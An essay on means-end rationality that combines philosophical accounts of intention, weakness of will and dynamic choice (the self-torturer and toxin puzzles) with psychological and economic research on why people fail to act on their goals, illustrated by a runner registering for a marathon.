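If an intention is a disposition to plan for an end and take the means to it, an agent can have the intention even on an occasion when it produces nothing, just as a fragile vase is still fragile when it survives a fall by landing on a carpet. Finlay describes intentions as dispositions to keep track of a goal, and he accepts that strong emotion can make people overlook an intention. But he thinks such a lapse may be a failure of memory, which would be a fault in the agent's beliefs. He also suggests that the agent may not really have the intention at that moment, and that we say she does only because this is simpler.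 He adds that the standard examples are different anyway, since the smoker, for instance, hasn't forgotten anything.

Like forgetting, anxiety can block a disposition. Ines might stare at the form at five to twelve, knowing exactly what it is for, and be too anxious to fill it in.

The dispositional view explains how an agent could break the norm, but not what would be wrong with breaking it. The vase made no mistake by surviving, and if an end is only a disposition, it is unclear why an agent that fails to act on it is irrational rather than merely doing something unusual. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, and could not see how this gives the man even a weak reason to turn one on. Hubin replies that having an end involves more than being disposed to act, since people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings but don't value doing so.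 One might add that the agent regrets missed opportunities, though Hubin suspects Quinn would have said that this doesn't supply a reason either.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that someone who wills an end commits herself to a law that also covers other occasions, including when she is tempted to do something else. If she always let "difficulty or dread or dullness" divert her, she would never will anything. She would be moved by one desire after another, and there would be no agent there. Finlay objects that this gives her a reason not to skip the means every time, but leaves her free to skip them often, much as people can sometimes skip brushing their teeth. He also asks why someone couldn't reasonably choose not to be this kind of agent, since some Buddhists and existentialists reject the idea of such a self.

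Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, criticises a different part of Korsgaard's view, her claim that people who choose an end endorse it as something they have reason to pursue. But a man might burn his roommate's books out of spite without thinking that this is good in any way. Another might go out for a bottle of rum while thinking that he shouldn't, and persist when the first shop is closed and the second has sold out. Wallace calls this kind of effectiveness "cleverness". It seems to be a form of rationality, because if the man were still determined to have rum at midnight and only one shop in town sold it, he would be irrational not to go there.

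Wallace concludes that means-end rationality applies to anyone who is committed to bringing about an end, whether or not she thinks the end is good. This rules out many supposed violations. If the man only believes that it would be best to stay sober, he hasn't adopted sobriety as an end, so his trip to the shop shows a mistake in his choice of end rather than a failure to take the means.

On Wallace's account, violations are possible but hard to sustain. If Ines noticed that she could run only by intending to register, and that she had no such intention, she might conclude that she couldn't run. She would then stop intending to run, since Wallace holds that nobody intends what she believes she can't do. So she seems able to stay incoherent only while she doesn't put these beliefs together. Finlay could call that a fault in her beliefs. Wallace could agree, since he explains the norm through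 requirements on belief, but he would still say that she had the end without intending the means.

### Once, often and always

Donald Davidson approached irrationality through the problem of interpreting another person. An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and ends to someone together, rather than one at a time, in a way that makes sense of what he says and does. She can do this only if she takes him to be largely consistent and to act mostly on what he believes and wants. Davidson concluded that a person can be irrational only if he is mostly rational, because otherwise there would be no grounds for attributing to him the beliefs and ends he is supposed to be failing to act on.

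Suppose Ines has trained all summer for a race, booked a hotel and turned down an invitation to a wedding on the same day. On Friday she sits in front of the entry form, knows that the noon deadline is her last chance, and doesn't submit it. At five past twelve she writes to the organisers to beg for a late place. For Davidson, nearly everything she has done makes sense only if she intends to run, so by not submitting the form she failed to pursue an end she had. On the dispositional view, she was still disposed to pursue that end, but something blocked the disposition. On Korsgaard's view, she was still committed to running and broke that commitment.

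Finlay would have to say that she gave up the marathon shortly before noon and took it up again shortly afterwards. People do change their minds twice in ten minutes, but she never decided against running, and nothing in her plans changed. If our only reason to think her intention vanished is that she didn't act on it, we are revising her end to fit her behavior, as the king revised his orders to fit what the little prince did. It is simpler to say that she kept her end and failed to take the means.

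Suppose instead that she misses the deadline for four races out of five, year after year. She may still have the end each time, if the failures have a common cause, such as a dread of official forms. But it becomes more plausible that she simply likes training and finds it easier with a race in view. Korsgaard's account doesn't specify how often someone can fail to take the means and still be committed to the end.

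In a passage Finlay quotes, Raz says that failing to pursue the means doesn't by itself establish that someone lacked the end, and that the absence of conflict, guilt and remorse matters too. Finlay replies that people can have these feelings about things they merely wanted, or thought they ought to have pursued. Ines's other plans are better evidence. If she books the hotel and turns down the wedding every time, she is treating the race as settled. If she keeps the weekend free for whatever comes up, she probably only wishes she were going to run.

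The extreme case is a man who has said for forty years that he is going to write a novel but has never written a line, cleared an afternoon or looked for an idea. His regret may be sincere, but on all three accounts he has no intention of writing a novel, only a wish that he would. He can still have other ends, since he pays his rent and gets to work on time, and those actions give an interpreter plenty of evidence about his ends. An agent that never took the means to anything would have no ends at all. The argument that failure is impossible is right about such an agent, but it doesn't follow that every failure shows the end was missing, because an agent that takes the means to some of its ends can still fail to take the means to others.

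## In what ways do people fail to act on their goals?

To register for her marathon, Ines has to find out that there is a deadline, judge how long the form will take, decide to fill it in, and remember to do so. Then she has to do it instead of something more familiar or pleasant. She could fail at any of these steps, but few of the failures would make her means-end incoherent. In most of the failures that psychologists and economists have measured, people have false beliefs about the means, intend to take the means but don't, or give up the goal.

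### Not seeing the means, or misjudging them

If it never occurs to Ines that races have deadlines, she violates neither the narrow requirement nor the wider standard, because both depend on what she believes. But if she suspects there is a deadline and could look it up in a minute, she falls short of the wider standard by not checking, because checking is also an action she can take and, given what she believes, it would serve her ends.

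People often avoid checking their progress toward their goals. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that few people monitor their household energy use, check their bank balances regularly or keep track of what they eat. Psychologists call this the ostrich problem and trace it to people's desire to think well of themselves. But someone who would rather feel good than save money may serve their goals by not looking at their balance.

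Monitoring progress seems to help people who want to change. Across 138 interventions that got people to track their progress, behaviour changed by d = 0.40, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People can also misjudge a means they know about. Undergraduates underestimate how long their coursework will take, and people who set goals when calm or well fed fail to allow for how they will feel when agitated or hungry. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) measured what such a mistake can cost, using the attendance and billing records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay $12 for a single visit, $100 for ten visits, or $70 to $85 a month for unlimited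 visits.

Members who chose the monthly contract without a subsidy from their employer went to the gym an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, and 80 per cent of them would have saved money with ten-visit passes. The average loss over a whole membership was about $600. DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. The gym users among them expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, whereas the members in the records averaged 4.17.

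For someone who will go 9.5 times a month, an $80 monthly fee comes to $8.42 a visit, and the monthly contract is the best choice. A member who expected to go that often when she signed up met both standards, but she was wrong about her own future behaviour.

The forecasts came from a small group of people who were not in the attendance records. A 2022 field experiment by Mariana Carrera and colleagues addressed this weakness by comparing gym members' forecasts with their own visits. It also found that people expected to go more often than they did. Overestimates can be useful, though. Sheeran and Webb describe research by Ying Zhang and Ayelet Fishbach in which people who set optimistic goals tried harder and performed better than those who set realistic ones, even if they fell short of the goal.

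### Intending the end but not the means

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, distinguish goal intentions, such as "I intend to get fit", from behavioural intentions, such as intending to exercise five times a week. A person is means-end incoherent if she intends to get fit and believes she will do so only if she now intends to exercise, but does not intend to exercise. Philosophers have argued about this failure most, but there is little direct evidence of how common it is. To detect it, a researcher would have to measure a person's end, her belief about what the end requires, and her intention about the means at the same moment.

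Research on preparation comes closest to showing means-end incoherence. Sheeran and Webb report that people who strongly intend to use a condom often fail to make sure they have one or to agree on it with their partner. Some of these people may be incoherent, but others may have meant to buy condoms and forgotten, or assumed that their partner would bring one. Still others, as Finlay would say, may no longer have had the goal.

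### Intending the means but not taking them

Psychologists have a lot of data on whether people do what they intend to do. In a review of 422 studies, Paschal Sheeran found a correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 109 results from 47,548 people, gives a correlation of 0.41 for exercise. These correlations are high by the standards of psychology, but they are consistent with many failures to act. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Most of the mismatches come from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to.

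Correlations can't show whether intentions cause behaviour, since people who already exercise are likely both to intend to exercise and to do it. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened participants' intentions. On average, intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour changed by d = 0.36.

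The effect of the intentions themselves may be smaller than 0.36. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments whose treatments hardly changed intentions (d = 0.07) but still changed behaviour (d = 0.20). The treatments probably worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more.

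Later meta-analyses found the same pattern, although the size of the gap varied:

| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran (2006), many behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau (2012), physical activity | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues (2016), physical activity and healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

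Some people who don't act on their intentions have changed their minds since they filled in the questionnaire, so it would be wrong to conclude that people are irrational half the time. Someone who intends in January to take up swimming and decides against it in March is not being incoherent. In a study by Mark Conner and Gaston Godin, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time, but at only 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable.

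Other people fail because they meet obstacles. A woman who intends to swim on Tuesday but finds the pool closed has not violated any norm of rationality. Intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because they are short of time and money and the same goal takes more of both.

### Forgetting, and neglecting a rule one can state

People can forget an intention within seconds. In an experiment by Gilles Einstein and colleagues, 8 per cent of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended five seconds earlier, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention. If Ines intends on Thursday to register on Friday morning, but forgets because she is absorbed in her work, she still intends both the end and the means, so she is means-end coherent. She may also have met the wider standard, unless she knew she was likely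 to forget and could easily have set an alarm.

More strangely, people sometimes remember what they have to do and still don't try to do it. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal lobe damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not raise it.

In *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley found a milder version of this in healthy adults. Participants watched pairs of letters and numbers flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and read aloud only the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign appeared. A plus meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus meant the left.

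Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of trials, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they had started. They had explained the rule correctly before they began, and everyone could still state it at the end of the block. Two pieces of paper on the table also showed which side went with which sign. The experimenters then drew more attention to the rule by asking participants to repeat it, and by asking half of them about the sign after every trial. Seven of the 15 soon began to follow the rule, so they had evidently been able to before.

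Duncan and Baddeley repeated the experiment with other groups. Five of seven patients with frontal lobe damage ignored the sign. Some of the 41 people in their sixties also ignored it, but all of them followed the rule by the end of the third block, in which the experimenter pointed out each mistake. In three groups, people who did worse on a test of novel problem-solving were more likely to ignore the sign (correlations of 0.38, 0.54 and 0.56).

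Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, called this phenomenon goal neglect. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, report that such failures depend on the total complexity of the instructions, not on how much a person has to do at any moment. Duncan and Baddeley had already found tentative evidence of this when they added a second task, pressing a key whenever a dot appeared. People who heard about the dots after the long instructions for the letters missed an average of 6.61 dots in the first block, while people who heard about the dots first missed 3.17. However, the groups were small, and the order made no difference to how often people ignored the plus or minus sign.

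Goal neglect may be the best experimental evidence of means-end incoherence. Duncan and Baddeley think that the rule never becomes one of the goals that control what the participant does. If so, he intends to do the task as instructed and believes that this requires switching sides, but does not intend to switch. Alternatively, he may intend to switch, but the sign fails to trigger the intention, as when Ines forgets the form. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

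On either reading, the experiments are relevant to Wallace's suggestion that people stay incoherent only while they fail to put their attitudes together. As he would expect, many participants corrected themselves once they attended to the rule. But eight of the original 15 did not recover promptly even after repeating the rule aloud. To recover, they may also have needed to notice that they weren't following it.

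### If-then plans

A common remedy for forgetting is to decide in advance when and how to act. Ines could tell herself, "If I have finished dinner on Thursday, then I will open the form." Psychologists call this an implementation intention, or an if-then plan. According to Sheeran and Webb, the plan makes the chosen moment come to mind easily and links it to the response, so the person acts almost automatically when it arrives. In Bratman's terms, Ines is filling in her partial plan to register.

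In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran published the first large meta-analysis, which combined 94 tests. They found that people who made if-then plans did better than people who only intended to reach their goal (d = 0.65). In 2024, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published a meta-analysis of 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions* gives the average effect in the 2024 analysis as 0.36 for all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behaviour.

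Even these averages may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. One method of correcting for this reduced the overall figure only slightly, to 0.35, while another reduced it to 0.15. So if-then plans probably help, but less than psychologists believed in 2006. They helped more when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, rehearsed the plan, and put it in if-then form.

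*Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) discusses the benefits of if-then planning for memory, attention and emotional control as well as behaviour. But an if-then plan can't do much for someone who has overlooked a deadline or no longer cares about a race.

### Acting from habit

Habits can also keep people from acting on their intentions. Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop but, on reaching the usual junction, rides straight home. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour. At first, experience makes intentions better predictors, because people who have done something before tend to have stable intentions about it. Once further experience makes the behaviour automatic, intentions predict it less well.

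Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to tell whether an animal is acting for a goal or from habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the classic version in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with an injection that made the rat ill, and put the rats back at the lever without delivering any food. Rats averse to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than rats averse to the free food.

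Because no food arrived during the test, the rats could not have learned then that pressing was unrewarding. They must have combined what they knew about the lever's effect with how much they now wanted that effect. An act is a means to a goal in the animal's own psychology when it is produced in this way. In 1982 Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing even when the food repelled them. Their pressing had become a habit, triggered by the lever whether or not they still wanted the food.

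The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained participants to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Participants who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that extra training made no difference in two attempts to repeat this experiment, or in three variants of other experiments. Eva Pool led another attempt across four laboratories, published in 2022, which also found no overall effect.

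These failures cast doubt on whether a few days of button-pressing can create a habit, but not on whether people have habits. In 2011 David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less if it was stale, but those who usually did ate about as much either way, even though they didn't like the stale popcorn.

The cyclist who rides past the bookshop is means-end coherent because he intended both to stop there and to turn at the junction. He missed the turn while his mind was elsewhere. The popcorn eater falls short of the wider standard if his eating counts as a choice, because it serves nothing he wants. If his hand moves without his choosing anything, the standard does not apply.

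### Putting it off

People also postpone things they remember, want to achieve, and don't habitually avoid. Economists explain much of this by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now compared with everything later.

Suppose Ines is considering hill sprints on Friday. The effort would lower her utility by 6 units on Friday, and the benefit would raise it by 8 on Saturday. She gives full weight to the present day and half weight to every later day.

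- On Thursday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the session is worth ½ × (−6) + ½ × 8 = 1. She plans to do it.
- On Friday, the effort is in the present and the benefit is still in the future, so the session is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2. She stays at home.

Ines has learned nothing new about the sprints. On Friday, a Saturday session looks worth 1 for the same reason that a Friday session looked worth 1 on Thursday, so she may put the session off every day.

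Ordinary impatience wouldn't make her change her mind like this. If she halved the value of an outcome for each day she had to wait for it, Friday's session would be worth ½ × (−6) + ¼ × 8 = −1 on Thursday and −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 on Friday, so she would never have planned it.

What Ines does next depends on whether she can predict her own behaviour. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call a person naive if she expects to stick to her plan, and sophisticated if she foresees that she won't. A naive Ines will keep planning sprints and missing them. A sophisticated Ines would accept a loss of up to 1 unit on Thursday to bind herself to the plan, for instance by promising to meet a friend at the bottom of the hill.

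DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym members behaved as if many of them were naive. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her contract, and she paid $187 in fees over that period. Cancelling took only a letter or a conversation at the front desk. A member who will never go again loses about $2.33 a day on a $70 monthly fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that if she would pay about $10 to avoid the trouble of cancelling, and had no present bias, she would wait no more than four or five days to cancel.

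If the member has present bias and gives future costs half the weight of immediate ones, the $10 effort of cancelling counts as only $5 when she puts it off until tomorrow. Waiting also means paying another day's fee of $2.33, but that counts as only about $1.17. Cancelling tomorrow therefore always looks better than cancelling today, and if she is naive, she believes each day that she will cancel on the next.

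DellaVigna and Malmendier considered other explanations. Members might have forgotten to cancel, but forgetting would not explain why they chose an expensive contract. They might have chosen it to make each visit free and so encourage themselves to go, but that would not explain why people overestimate how often they will go or why members cancel so late. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings. Still, DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control or about how efficiently they will get unpleasant things done.

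Experiments suggest that present bias is usually much weaker than in these examples. In a 2015 study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had participants divide tedious tasks between dates, then let them revise the division when the first date arrived. They found that people gave future effort about nine-tenths of the weight of present effort, and showed very little present bias in choices about money. With a weight of 0.9, Friday's sprints would be worth −6 + 0.9 × 8 = 1.2 on Friday, and Ines would do them. She would abandon her plan only if the effort were greater than 7.2, so a bias of this size matters mainly when the benefit is barely worth the effort.

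Someone who puts off a task because of present bias need not be means-end incoherent, as long as she could still do it another day. Whether she falls short of the wider standard depends on which day's weights count. Staying at home serves her ends best by her weights on Friday, but her weights on any other day imply that she ought to have run. The naive person's beliefs are easier to criticise, because after 30 mornings of not cancelling her membership she has good evidence that she won't cancel it tomorrow.

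### Giving in

A person may also have the means in mind and no reason to wait, but be tempted to do something else. Philosophers call giving in to such temptation "weakness of will", but they disagree about what weakness of will is.

Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) describes weakness of will as acting intentionally while judging that, all things considered, some other available act would be better. Davidson found this puzzling because two plausible principles together seem to imply that nobody ever acts this way. The first is that people who act intentionally do what they most want to do among the things they believe they are free to do. The second is that when people judge one act to be better than another, they want to do the better one more.

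Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. A judgement that something is best "all things considered" is conditional, because it states what a person's reasons support when she takes them together. To act, she must also judge unconditionally that this is the thing to do, and Davidson takes an intention to be a judgement of this second kind. The weak-willed person judges that her reasons, taken together, favour running, but judges unconditionally in favour of staying in bed. The two principles apply only to unconditional judgements, so she doesn't violate them. She is irrational because she fails to act on what she takes to be the best of her available reasons.

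Davidson thought that people can be weak-willed without giving in to pleasure. In one of his examples, a man in bed realises that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay where he is, because one night won't matter and getting up would spoil his sleep. Then he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. The obvious objection to Davidson's solution is that people sometimes seem to go further, judging without qualification that they should stay in bed and still getting up. Davidson's account rules this out, because it holds that anyone who gets up intentionally has judged in favour of getting up.

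Richard Holton, in "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), argued that philosophers had been discussing the wrong thing. He called acting against one's judgement akrasia, and held that weakness of will is dropping a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly in order to withstand desires that she expects to have later. Suppose that Ines is deciding on Tuesday morning whether to go for a run:

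| What happens | Does she act against her judgement? | Does she drop a resolution too readily? |
|---|---|---|
| She resolved on Sunday to run and still thinks it best, but stays in bed. | Yes | Yes |
| She resolved to run, but in her warm bed she persuades herself that rest would be wiser. | No | Yes |
| She thinks it best to run but never resolved to, and stays in bed. | Yes | No |
| She resolved to run and now thinks it best to rest her sore knee, but runs anyway. | Yes | No |

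The second case supports Holton's account, because people who give in often change their judgement first. Sheeran and Webb report that when people are torn between what they want to do and what they feel they should, they find justifications for indulging themselves. Davidson's definition excludes anyone who convinces themselves this way. The last case also fits Holton's account better, since it would be strange to call Ines weak-willed for running on a sore knee when her problem is stubbornness.

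Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either account. Alfred Mele surveyed people in 2010 and concluded that many connect weakness of will with acting against one's judgement. Joshua May and Holton ran further experiments and reported in 2012 that people consider both factors, among others, so the ordinary concept has no single definition.

Neither account explains why people give in on some occasions and not on others. A popular theory held that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower. In some experiments, participants who had just done a task requiring self-control no longer acted on their intentions to limit what they ate or drank. But in 2016, Martin Hagger led 23 laboratories in testing the basic effect on more than 2,000 people. The average effect was d = 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

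When Ines stays in bed even though she thinks it best to run, she usually falls short of the wider standard, unless her judgement is mistaken, as in Arpaly's cases, and staying in bed serves her ends better than she thinks. She need not be means-end incoherent, since missing one run rarely rules out a marathon. She would be incoherent if she knew this run was her last chance to get fit enough and still intended to race without intending to run that morning.

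Someone who is weak-willed only in Holton's sense, which is giving up resolutions too easily, can escape both charges. Suppose Ines resolves to run a marathon, but drops the plan on the first wet morning because the sofa now seems more attractive. She no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to take the means to it. At that moment she may also be doing what best serves her remaining goals. If she has gone wrong, it is in giving up the goal so easily.

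## Can every step be rational and the goal still be missed?

Ines went wrong at a particular time when she let the registration deadline pass, but her training depends on many choices. She has to run often enough before October, and no single run decides whether she will be fit. If every morning there is something she would rather do, she can skip every run without any single choice ruining her chances in the race. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

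### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out and compare the settings. He must then either stay at the setting he was on or move up by one and get $10,000. He may never go back down.

Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so each week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial. If he always does, he will have $10 million after a thousand turns, but he will be in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

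His preferences form a loop, as the flat-hunter's did. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. A decision theorist can say he is irrational simply because his preferences aren't transitive. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, call this the obstinate solution. They object that it doesn't explain what is wrong with his preferences, which seem to come from an ordinary liking for money and dislike of pain.

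Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that one setting can hurt more than the one before it even if the man can't feel the difference. Suppose he tries each setting many times and describes how it feels. He describes 0 and 1,000 differently, so the frequencies of his descriptions must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent, which would be evidence that the second hurts slightly more. He should therefore expect a little more pain from some turns of the dial, and eventually the extra money won't be worth the added pain.

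Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the setting on other occasions. They add that the puzzle arises even without hidden differences in pain. Suppose each cigarette has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing cancer, however many the smoker has had before. Twenty a day for 27 years would give her about an 86 per cent chance of cancer. She thinks no amount of smoking is worth that, but the next cigarette is worth its tiny risk. As long as she is healthy, she faces the same choice each time, so the next cigarette never stops being worth the risk. Under expected utility theory, it can't be rational for her to smoke for a while and then stop unless her preferences change.

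A defender of the theory could answer that she should never smoke. But people often take risks of this size for small pleasures, and it would be surprising if rationality required them to give up all such pleasures.

### Projects without a last chance

Quinn thought that most people resemble the self-torturer, and he compared the case to the connection between "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013). Sergio Tenenbaum develops this thought in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), which he and several critics discussed in a symposium in *Philosophical Inquiries* (2023).

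Suppose you want to write a book. Whenever you could work on it, you would rather do something else first, and no single moment's delay determines whether you finish an acceptable book. You would also rather work at any of those moments than never write the book. But if you always do what you most prefer at the time, you will never write it.

Unlike Ines's registration, the book has no last moment when you can act, because your goal doesn't specify how good or how long it must be, or when you must finish. Present bias can make this kind of delay worse, but the delay can happen without it. You could give the future its full weight and still find that one more minute of television does the book no harm.

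### The toxin

In 1983 Gregory Kavka described a case where the last step causes the trouble. Fumagalli quotes it at length in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021). A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but you may not hire a hypnotist, arrange a penalty for not drinking, or make yourself forget the facts.

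A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink. It seems that you can't intend to do something you are sure you won't do, so you don't get the million, apparently because you are rational.

Fumagalli distinguishes between the payoff of the whole course of action and the payoff still to come. At the start they are the same. By tomorrow afternoon they differ, because drinking is part of the most profitable plan you could carry out but makes the rest of your day worse. It would be more profitable to intend to drink and then not do it, but you can't plan that, because if you plan not to drink, you don't intend to drink.

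### Three ways to choose

Someone who chooses afresh each time compares only the options in front of him. A self-torturer who chooses this way ends up at setting 1,000. In the toxin case, someone who chooses this way would not drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. Because he can foresee this, he can't form the intention to drink it, so he can't win the money.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later and works backwards from it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the self-torturer prefers the higher of two settings if they are less than 300 apart, and the lower otherwise.

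- From any setting between 701 and 999, he would go on to 1,000. At 700 he would stop, because he prefers 700 to 1,000.
- From any setting between 401 and 699, he can therefore expect to end up at 700, which he prefers to staying. At 400 he would stop, because he prefers 400 to 700.
- By the same reasoning he would also stop at 100, so if he starts at 0, that is where he ends up, with $1 million.

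He has avoided agony, but he would rather be at 250. He stops at 100 only because he foresees that one more turn would lead him to 400. His stopping point also depends on where the dial happens to end. If the top setting were 900, the stopping points would be 600, 300 and 0, so he would turn down the first $10,000. Sophistication doesn't help with the toxin either, because you can't form the intention to drink it if you predict that you won't.

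A resolute chooser, in Edward McClennen's sense, picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out. The self-torturer might decide on setting 250 and stop there with $2.5 million, even though he would then prefer 251. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point and keep to it. A resolute chooser would also win the million by intending to drink the toxin, and would then drink it. David Gauthier defended such choices by arguing that an action can be rational as part of the best overall course the agent could adopt, even if it no longer benefits the agent when the time comes.

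Resolute people do better in both cases, but it is hard to see what reason you would have to drink once the money was in your account. Fumagalli takes a position between Gauthier and those who think nobody could rationally form the intention to drink. He argues that forming it can be rational, but only for people with enough control over forming and keeping their intentions. Someone who knows she would change her mind tomorrow can't win the prize by deciding tonight to be resolute.

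The toxin puzzle is also a weaker challenge to ordinary standards of rationality than it first appears. The billionaire pays you for intending to drink the toxin, so his offer gives you a reason to want that intention, which isn't the same as a reason to drink. If he offered a million dollars for believing that the Earth is flat, most people would fail to win that too, and nobody would conclude that their standards of evidence were at fault. The self-torturer's problem is harder to dismiss, because his pain comes from what he does.

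### Keeping an intention and resisting temptation

A plan to stop at 250 helps the self-torturer only if he shouldn't revise it when he gets there. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses three approaches to the puzzle, one of which concerns when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

Michael Bratman's answer, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), begins with people's limits. Plans spare people from rethinking the same decision and let others rely on what they will do. Ines would lose both benefits if she reconsidered the marathon every morning. She does better overall with a habit of not reconsidering unless something important changes. On Bratman's view, following this habit can be rational even on a day when reconsidering would have led to a slightly better choice.

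This is a good argument for leaving a settled question alone, but it is less useful once someone has reopened it. At setting 250, the self-torturer can see at a glance that another turn would bring him $10,000 and no noticeable pain. He saves almost no effort by refusing to think about it, and an agent without cognitive limits would save none.

Bratman later added that it can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present preference if one would later be glad to have done so and would regret having given up. This condition rightly treats the two puzzles differently. Someone who drinks the toxin will soon regret it. The self-torturer who goes past 250 can expect to find no better reason to stop at 251 or 252, and to regret having gone on by the time he reaches 1,000.

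The same condition seems to favour resisting temptation, which decision theorists usually understand as a temporary change in preferences. On Sunday, Ines prefers running on Tuesday to lying in. At six on Tuesday morning she prefers lying in, and by lunchtime she again thinks running would have been better. Thoma (2018), in *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality*, points out that someone like Ines seems to do better by her own standards if she resists, provided she doesn't have to pay for a way to commit herself in advance. So staying in bed seems instrumentally irrational. But getting up also seems instrumentally irrational, because it would go against her preferences at six o'clock.

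Thoma considers two kinds of argument for resisting temptation. Two-tier arguments, such as Bratman's, first assess a general habit or policy, then judge particular actions by it. Cooperation arguments treat Ines at different times as several people who all gain if each does her part. Thoma argues that both kinds fail if the agent's preferences among her options are the standard of rationality. For example, at six on Tuesday, Ines may agree that the habit of getting up is useful and still prefer to make an exception.

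We could instead judge Ines by something more stable than those preferences, such as how much she cares about fitness and sleep. Thoma holds that the arguments for keeping to her plan then either still fail or become redundant. If Ines cares enough about fitness for this run to be worth the lost sleep, staying in bed is already a mistake by that standard, and she needs no further argument for getting up.

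### The extended action

Tenenbaum thinks theories of rationality are mistaken to start from what an agent prefers or intends at a single moment. His own Extended Theory of Rationality starts from actions that take time, such as writing a book or baking a cake. Its basic principle is that someone pursuing an end should take some sufficient means to it. It follows that she should not pursue ends she knows she can't achieve together.

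Baking a cake leaves gaps between the steps for other activities. The baker turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. If she listens for too long, the eggs will collapse and there will be no cake, but one more millisecond of radio will never make the difference. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality must permit her to switch off the radio while she would still prefer to listen, and must require her to do so at some point, though it can't specify exactly when.

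If she never uses it, she has been irrational over the afternoon as a whole, even though she did nothing irrational at any moment. So according to Tenenbaum, every step can be rational even though the agent misses her goal through her own irrationality.

On Tenenbaum's theory, the self-torturer can't pursue both as much money as possible and a life without pain. He has to revise at least one of these ends, perhaps to "a significant amount of money" and "no more than a little pain", and then stop at any setting that achieves both. He may choose which revision to make.

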